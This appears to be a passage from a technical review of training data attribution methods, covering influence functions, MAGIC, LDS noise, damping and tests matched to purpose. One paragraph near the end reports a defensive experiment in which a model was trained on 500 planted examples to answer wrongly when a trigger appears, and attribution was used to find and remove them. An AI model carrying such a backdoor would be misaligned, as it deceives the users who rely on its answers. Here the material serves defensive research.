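The poor results in the first row may also exaggerate the difference in targets. Influence functions with EK-FAC predict the average output of models retrained on random halves of the data moderately well. But the leave-one-out comparison used only one retrained model per removed example, so chance variation in training could have hidden much of the effect of removing it.

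### Which training run does "influence" refer to?

Two models trained on the same data usually differ, because the random seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Let $f(S,\xi)$ be the behaviour of a model trained on the set $S$ with seed $\xi$. The influence of $z$ could then be an average over seeds or the effect in one particular run $\xi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[f(D,\xi)-f(D\setminus\{z\},\xi)\big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad f(D,\xi_0)-f(D\setminus\{z\},\xi_0)$$

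Suppose that with $z$ in the training set, half of all runs give the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. Without $z$, every run gives it 0.5. The average influence of $z$ is then zero, although its influence in any single run is either +0.4 or −0.4.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole distribution of outcomes as the target. By this standard, $z$ is highly influential because it makes the outcome unpredictable. The paper describes training examples that drastically change the distribution of a measurement without necessarily changing its mean, which a test on average outputs would miss. It also shows that influence functions arise as a limit of unrolled differentiation, without the usual assumption of a convex loss.

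Most tests use the average across training runs, which is hard to measure for a single example. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) examines how sensitive leave-one-out effects and attribution scores are to training noise. This noise can hide the effect of removing one example, as it probably did in Bae and colleagues' tests of SOURCE. If removing an example shifts the average output by a tenth of the standard deviation between seeds, it takes about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it for the estimated shift to be twice its standard error.

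Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the noise by fixing the run. They keep the starting parameters and the order of the data the same, so the output changes only when the data do. Each training example has a weight $w_z$, which is 1 in the original run. MAGIC works backwards through the run to find the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to every weight. It then predicts the loss after training on a subset $S$ by

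$$\hat f(S)=f(D)-\sum_{z\notin S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_z}$$

The derivatives don't depend on which examples are removed, so one calculation covers every subset, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains. Each new query needs another calculation, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, MAGIC's LDS for a ResNet-9 was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and existing methods scored no better than chance. MAGIC's LDS fell as the share removed rose to 20%, as one would expect from a derivative taken with all the data present. In the four-document example, MAGIC would give each of the three redundant statements a score of zero, as leave-one-out does.

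The comparison methods were TRAK and EK-FAC, which researchers usually grade on average outputs. Some of what MAGIC predicts is specific to one training run, and a perfect predictor of the average would miss it. The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 therefore reflects both the difference in targets and MAGIC's more accurate calculation. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that MAGIC, averaged over seeds, would also predict average outputs almost perfectly. Grading all the methods on average outputs would show how much each cause contributes to the gap.

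MAGIC also requires a training process that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, and many standard ones don't. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

### When two methods share a target

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared two unrolled methods on a target that both try to estimate. To measure that target, they removed one example from the batch at a single training step, replayed the rest of the recorded run, and calculated the change in loss on a validation example. They define influence as the effect of one use of an example in one run, so an example that appears in several epochs has a separate influence each time.

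SGD-influence assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas AdamW-influence follows AdamW, the optimizer that trained the models. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradients and their squares, so the effect of removing an example persists in those averages as well as in the parameters. The table gives Spearman correlations between the estimated and actual effects at each model's highest and lowest learning rates.

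| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
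| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

SGD-influence estimates the effect less accurately because it assumes the wrong optimizer. Neither different targets nor seed noise can explain these gaps, because the replayed run is the same apart from the removed example.

The remaining errors in AdamW-influence come mainly from treating the effect of a removal as linear at every step. They grow with the learning rate and the number of training steps left after the removal. For examples removed near the end of training, the method ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of each example's error that needs no retraining. On MNIST, the estimate's rank correlation with the actual error was 0.83 to 0.89.

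Predicting a training example's effect further ahead is closer to what someone selecting data wants to know, but the prediction gets worse as the horizon grows, so a shorter horizon can be more useful. One data selection experiment used predicted effects $K$ steps later to choose training examples. On the MNIST perceptron, the best of four horizons was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. The growing prediction error may be one reason one-step gradient scores sometimes perform competitively in practical tasks.

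### How noise changes the LDS

The LDS also suffers from seed noise, even though it removes a large part of the data at once. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out by how much. Let $\lambda$ now be the variance in output between seeds divided by the variance between training subsets. If a test averages $R$ runs per subset, noise reduces the Pearson version of the LDS from its true value $\rho$ to

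$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The median $\lambda$ over queries was 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on QNLI (a question-answering dataset) and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText. Putting these values into the formula gives the score that a perfect method would receive:

| Test | 1 run per subset | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
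| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With five runs, a score of 0.50 would correspond to a noise-free score of about 0.65 on CIFAR-10 but 0.51 on QNLI, so comparing scores across datasets is misleading. Within one test, the noise lowers every method's score by about the same factor, so it rarely explains why one method beats another.

The CIFAR-10 figure also helps explain why leave-one-out tests are so noisy. If the effects of training examples roughly add up, removing one random image out of 50,000 produces 12,500 times less variance between training sets than drawing random halves. With the same seed noise, $\lambda$ would be about 43,000. For a perfect method to score 0.9, the test would then need about 180,000 runs per removed image, compared with 15 runs per subset for random halves.

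Noise in the attribution scores, by contrast, affects some methods much more than others. Vary and colleagues use a similar formula for it, replacing $R$ with the number of trained models used to compute the scores. By that formula, using ten models instead of one can raise a method's LDS by at most a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

TRAK came close to that limit in Bae and colleagues' FashionMNIST test, where using ten models more than tripled its LDS. Its scores from one model must have been nearly all noise. TracIn's LDS barely changed, so more models would hardly help it. TracIn therefore beat TRAK with one model because its scores were less noisy, not because it had a better target. The same calculation suggests that with unlimited models, EK-FAC would reach about 0.49 and SOURCE about 0.54, narrowing SOURCE's lead from 0.16 with one model to about 0.05. Noise in the scores therefore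 explains much, but not all, of SOURCE's single-model lead.

Using few subsets causes a third distortion, because the ordinary Spearman formula then gives values that are too close to zero on average. For normally distributed data with a true correlation of 0.50, the average result is 0.41 with four subsets and 0.49 with 50. Averaging over thousands of queries doesn't remove this bias. With a correction, Vary and colleagues needed 32 subsets on CIFAR-10 to match the accuracy of the ordinary formula with 96.

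They also estimated the seed noise from two runs per subset, which let them reproduce the usual five-run LDS with two to five times fewer retrained models. The corrections make the LDS more accurate with less retraining, but they don't change what it measures.

### Damping and other settings

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* measured how much the LDS depends on settings that researchers often leave at their defaults. For one version of influence functions, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. Differences in LDS between published methods can be smaller than that increase.

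Park and colleagues had found that keeping more numbers per compressed gradient could lower TRAK's LDS, even though it preserves more information. The study traced this to untuned damping. TRAK used no damping by default, and keeping more numbers brings the matrix it inverts closer to having no inverse, which makes the scores unstable. When the study tuned the damping, keeping more numbers raised the LDS.

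The best checkpoint also varied. Scores from the fifth epoch worked best for a perceptron on MNIST but poorly for a ResNet-9 on photographs of cats and dogs. The study does not explain why later checkpoints sometimes gave a lower LDS.

Choosing settings by LDS requires many retrained models, so the study proposes a way to choose damping from the trained model alone. If $g$ is the query's gradient and $F$ is the average of the products $\nabla\ell(z)\nabla\ell(z)^\top$ over the training set, it computes

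$$\xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}},\qquad t_k=g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}Fg$$

where $\lambda$ is the damping, and picks the $\lambda$ for which the average $\xi$ over some test queries is closest to 0.5. When the damping is far larger than the curvature, $\xi$ approaches 1 and the score reduces to gradient similarity. A value of 0.5 keeps part of the curvature correction while limiting its effect in nearly flat directions. Across six combinations of data, model and compression, this rule generally did much better than no damping and often came close to the best LDS.

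The PBRF can't guide the choice of damping, because damping is part of its definition. More damping brings influence functions closer to the PBRF by reducing the errors from the linear approximation and from solving the equations, but it also moves the PBRF further from ordinary retraining. Tuning damping on the LDS avoids this problem but fits the scores to random subsets of one size, and the best damping for those subsets may not be the best for predicting the effect of removing a single example.

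## Is there a single quality that all the tests measure?

The tests do not all measure the same quality, because scores that are exactly right for one test can do worse on another than scores that are less accurate for the first. Much of the disagreement between existing methods comes from poor estimates, but some of it would remain even if every method were exact.

### What a single quality would require

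If all the tests measured one quality but weighted errors differently, two imperfect methods could still rank in a different order from one test to the next. For example, a method that is wrong only about the few most important examples might do well on the LDS and badly in a removal test. But a perfect method would have no errors, so it could score below a worse method only by chance.

Coarse tests complicate this criterion. Fact tracing gives full marks to any scores that put the right documents first, so a perfect grade doesn't show that the scores are right in any other way. Fact tracing could still be a coarser measure of the same quality that retraining measures, but only if the scores that exactly match the retraining results also put the right documents first.

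The tests do not measure a single quality in the four-document example, where ranking documents by the fact labels does better on the fact-tracing test but worse on the leave-one-out test than ranking them by exact leave-one-out effects. Chang and colleagues' Wikipedia results suggest the same for a real model, since the sentences labelled as stating a fact raised the answer's probability less than the sentences TrackStar chose. Ranking by exact tail-patch scores would therefore probably put other sentences above the labelled ones for many facts, and so do badly at fact tracing.

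The retraining tests have more in common. If we ignore random differences between runs, they all depend on the function $f_q(S)$, the behaviour on query $q$ after training on the set $S$. Anyone who knew the whole function could compute every leave-one-out effect, predict how the models in an LDS test behave on the query, and find the best set of $k$ examples to remove. But with $n$ examples the function has $2^n$ values, one for each subset, and an attribution method provides only $n$ scores.

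A single type of test may need more than one ranking. In the four-document example, removing the fourth document does the most damage if only one document is removed, but removing the three statements does the most damage if three are removed. The top three documents in any ranking include its top one, so no ranking gives the best choice in both cases.

### Errors and different questions

Better estimates have already removed some of the disagreement between tests, without requiring a choice between two ideas of quality. Yu and colleagues improved gradient methods in both fact tracing and the removal test by switching to log-odds. Training Sun and colleagues' text embedding on retraining results raised its LDS to about that of a good gradient method.

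Other disagreements involve no error. In Li and colleagues' logistic regression, ranking the training images by the effect of one gradient step and by the effect of re-optimisation gave nearly unrelated orders. The two effects also agreed on whether an image helped or harmed the query only 52% of the time, about what chance would produce. Estimating one effect more accurately would therefore not bring a method closer to the other.

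Representation similarity can be an exact answer too, although to an unusual question. Li and colleagues show this by freezing a network's features $\phi$ and considering only a linear readout, $f_w(x)=w^\top\phi(x)$. If one gradient step raises the readout for a training input $z$, whatever its label, the weights change from $w$ to $w+\eta\,\phi(z)$. The readout for the query then changes by exactly

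$$\eta\,\phi(q)^\top\phi(z)$$

which is the similarity score multiplied by the step size. The score does badly at finding wrong labels because this imaginary step ignores labels, and a more precise calculation of the same score wouldn't help.

Li and colleagues added two signals that representation similarity leaves out, the model's error on the query and its error on the training example. They used the result to find the training examples with wrong answers in their science-question data. With neither signal, AUPRC was 0.100, the same as guessing. With both, it was 0.984, although the last layer reached only 0.320. Neither signal was enough alone. The way of comparing features stayed the same, so the improvement came from the added signals.

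### How far the methods agree with one another

Low agreement between two methods does not by itself show which kind of disagreement is involved. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared the scores of 12 methods directly. The methods fall into four families, based on loss gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models, and shared words. One of the gradient methods has a Hessian correction. The researchers fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets, and compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

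Researchers computed rank correlations between the attribution methods' scores for each query and averaged them over queries. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents, fitted a simple classifier on 80% of them and measured its accuracy on the rest.

Pairwise accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only within families. Between families, only pairings of a word-matching method with an embedding model exceeded 0.65. The groupings were fairly stable across models and datasets. Rank correlations were weaker and showed clear agreement within a family only for the embedding models.

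Schoenegger and Roth describe the rank correlation between the gradient methods and the Hessian-corrected method as negligible, although pairwise accuracy was high. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents but not on the ranking of the whole dataset. They suggest this may explain why methods from different families often do similarly well in applications.

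But a ranking is the order of all its pairs, and Kendall's τ, which they also computed, is calculated from those pairs. If τ is near zero, the two rankings can't agree well on random pairs from the whole dataset.

The classifier makes it look as if they can. If $x$ is the standardised difference between the first method's scores for documents $a$ and $b$, the estimated probability that the second method ranks $a$ higher is

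$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-wx}}$$

The only thing the classifier learns is the weight $w$, separately for each query. A positive weight keeps the first method's order and a negative weight reverses it. (Standardising the differences also moves the cut-off slightly.) If the two methods agree on 25% of pairs, the classifier can reverse the order and be right on 75%. Its accuracy is therefore at most about

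$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}$$

An average accuracy of 0.75 requires an average $|\tau|$ of at least 0.5. If the average τ is close to zero, then τ must be positive in some cases and negative in others. For example, τ could be +0.5 for half the queries and −0.5 for the other half, which would give an average τ of zero and an accuracy of 0.75 for every query.

A sign that flips between queries would thus explain the result without any special agreement on pairs. Correlations for individual queries would show whether this happened, but the published correlations are averages over queries, and the tables cover other matters, such as the stability of the groupings. Flips would be surprising, because a curvature correction rescales directions and shouldn't normally reverse an order. The paper's formula for the Hessian-corrected score does have a minus sign that the other gradient scores lack, but that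 alone would reverse the order for every query and make the average correlation strongly negative.

The possible reversal matters to anyone who wants to replace a compute-heavy method with a lighter one. The classifier learns the direction from 1,600 pairs that the compute-heavy method has already ranked. Without those pairs, a user wouldn't know when to reverse the lighter method's list and could choose the documents that the compute-heavy method ranks last.

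Agreement near the top of the list, like that between Li and colleagues' one-step and re-optimisation rankings, could better explain why methods perform similarly in applications. However, Schoenegger and Roth also used a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, and again found clear agreement only between the embedding models.

The low agreement between families could come from errors in the scores or from the families measuring different things. The study doesn't establish which, because it doesn't compare any of the scores with retrained models. The researchers' reading of individual examples suggests that at least some of the disagreement comes from measuring different kinds of similarity. BM25 often matched examples on instructions that many prompts repeat. Gradient and embedding methods more often grouped examples with the same kind of answer, even when they shared few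 words.

### Should one test be the standard?

Park and colleagues argue that an attribution method is useful to the extent that it predicts how a model would behave if trained on a different subset of the data. They consider it too subjective to judge a method by reading its top-ranked examples. They accept that tasks such as finding mislabelled data can be useful proxies, but say the scores may depend too much on the task's details to be compared across problems. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well a method predicts the results of retraining, works for any task or type of data. Retraining can also show that examples that look convincing have little effect on the model, as is the case for many documents that BM25 finds.

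Even people who accept this view have to choose which change to predict. Datamodels fitted on small and large subsets can rank examples differently and both be correct, and Park and colleagues say that the right output to measure depends on the setting. For people who have only the finished model, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* instead proposes further training, with adjustment and averaging, as the gold standard. This measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example.

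Some of the researchers who developed datamodels and TRAK later gave an ICML tutorial, *Data Attribution at Scale*, which classifies attribution by purpose and treats "predictive data attribution" as one of several categories. Cherian's reading-group slides, *Data Attribution*, list three types, which are corroborative (such as citations), game-theoretic (such as Data Shapley) and predictive (such as influence functions and datamodels).

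Jiao and colleagues argue for grading attribution methods by how useful they are in applications. They say retraining tests take too much computation for large language models, and that even a feasible test wouldn't fully show how useful a method is for a particular job. Grading by application also lets researchers compare attribution methods with other kinds of tools. For example, if a safety classifier finds unsafe examples better than any attribution method, someone who only wants to find those examples should use the classifier.

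Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, apply this standard to decisions about what a model should learn from next. They argue that past influence is a poor guide to these decisions because a document that helped form an ability may be redundant once the model has it. Other documents may become useful only after the model has learned something else. The value of a data change therefore depends on the current checkpoint, the rest of the data mixture and the amount of training left.

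One proposal is to use attribution to identify properties of useful documents, which developers could then look for in new data without computing attribution scores again. The proposed test compares the resulting selection rule on new data with rules that need less compute, such as quality classifiers. Total compute must be equal, including the compute used to discover the property. By its own terms, the proposal fails if rules derived from attribution don't do better in this comparison. It was presented without experiments, so whether they do better remains an open question.

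Usefulness is the right standard for choosing a tool, but it doesn't provide a single measure of attribution quality. No method performed best on all of Jiao and colleagues' tasks. Their results support Park and colleagues' complaint about task details, since LESS found most of the unsafe examples in one dataset but did no better than guessing when the queries changed. Jiao and colleagues describe application tests as complementary to retraining tests. The safety classifier shows that a method can do well in an application without measuring influence.

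*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes a more basic distinction between sources that corroborate an output and sources that contribute to it. A source corroborates an output if it supports what the output says, for instance by containing the same words or logically implying the claim. It does not have to be in the training data, and it would support the same claim just as well if a different model had made it. A training source contributes to an output if training without it would have changed the output.

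They distinguish two ways of measuring that change, by the loss or by the meaning of the answer. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If it would say "at least 3,000 kilometers" without a certain document in its training data, the document contributed to the answer's meaning. If it would instead say "3,475,000 meters", the document didn't contribute to the meaning, even if the loss on the original wording changed a lot. They recommend more work on measuring changes in meaning, because existing methods mostly estimate changes in loss.

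This distinction explains the reversal in fact tracing better than bad estimates do. Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark uses labels for corroboration to grade methods meant to estimate contribution. A source can both corroborate and contribute, as when a model repeats a memorised passage, but neither implies the other. Worledge and colleagues' framework, however, doesn't specify which contribution test to use. It defines contribution by the effect of removing one source, so when several documents state the same fact, possibly none of them counts as contributing.

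### Choosing a test for a purpose

| Purpose | Behaviour | Change to the data | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a claim's source | None | None | None |
| Removing a behaviour | How often the model shows it on new prompts | Delete the selected examples together | The retraining that the developer plans to do |
| Paying contributors | The performance or revenue that is to be shared | Remove all of one contributor's data, with different groups of other contributors present | Retraining for each group |

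A doctor who wants to check a model's claim about a drug needs a document that supports it, and no counterfactual is involved. A suitable test is the share of claims for which a supporting document appears near the top of the results. People or a well-checked language model can judge the support. One good source is often enough, so the test needn't reward finding every supporting document. Worledge and colleagues note an exception for claims about whether a drug works, which might require all the relevant studies. Word matching is a sensible first method, and the search can include recent papers that weren't in the model's training data.

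If the developer instead wants to know whether the model learned the claim from those documents, they would have to remove all the supporting documents at once, retrain the model and ask it again.

When a developer wants to remove a behaviour, the best test of an attribution method is a trial of the planned deletion. The developer removes as many of the method's highest-ranked examples as they are willing to lose, retrains under several random seeds, and compares the result with random removal. The LDS is less suitable because it removes random examples, usually far more than the developer would delete. The trial should also measure the model's other abilities, since a large deletion can damage them.

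Li and colleagues ran such a trial on the model they had trained to give wrong answers when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. TracIn's top 500 examples, ranked by the answer's logit, included about 420 of the 500 planted to teach this behaviour. Removing TracIn's top 500 cut the rate of triggered wrong answers from 81% to 5.3%. Removing all 500 planted examples cut it to 5.0%, so the 80 or so that TracIn missed had little effect. Gradient similarity, TRAK and LESS found few of the planted examples, and removing the examples they ranked highest left the rate near 81%.

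The queries have to show the behaviour itself. TracIn's AUPRC of 0.872 came from queries that combined the trigger, the right context and the wrong answer. With three other combinations of query and target answer, none of the outputs that Li and colleagues measured gave an AUPRC above 0.309. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) points out that attribution from a single query can favour examples with similar syntax, so using many different queries may also help.

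Deleting whole documents is sometimes the wrong intervention. In an experiment discussed by Matlin and colleagues, Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a 160-million-parameter language model. Removing the highest-scored 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but accuracy on LAMBADA, the word-prediction test, fell by 13%. The document scores reflected common function words and isolated high-scoring words in harmless text as well as toxic passages.

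Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the gradients of non-toxic queries and looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens. The tokens in these clusters made up about 2% of all tokens, and penalising them during training cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 without making the model much less fluent. A test that only deleted documents would not have shown that the scores could be used this way.

Paying contributors involves a decision about fairness as well as a prediction. Suppose two publishers supply the same fact, which is worth $100 to the developer, and either copy is enough. Removing one publisher's data changes nothing, so both receive zero if payment is based on leave-one-out effect. The Shapley value averages what each publisher adds over the orders in which they could have joined. The first to join adds $100 and the second adds nothing, so each receives $50.

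Cherian's slides give three of the properties that justify this rule. A contributor whose data never changes the result gets nothing, and two contributors whose data always have the same effect get equal amounts. If the performance score is the sum of two other scores, each contributor's payment is the sum of their payments under those two scores. These properties describe a fair division, and no retraining experiment can show whether they are the right ones.

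The unit of removal should be everything a contributor owns. If one of the two publishers registered its copy under two names, there would be three equal shares of $33.33, and that publisher would collect $66.67. Counting that publisher's two entries as one contribution restores the equal split, if the developer knows who owns what.

A test of a payment method should compare amounts, since a method can rank contributors correctly and still pay them far too much or too little. It should also check that payments stay nearly the same when the calculation is repeated, which Worledge and colleagues list as a requirement for compensating authors. Ten contributors form 1,024 possible groups, few enough to retrain a small model on each, calculate the Shapley values directly, and measure how far the method's payments differ from them in dollars.
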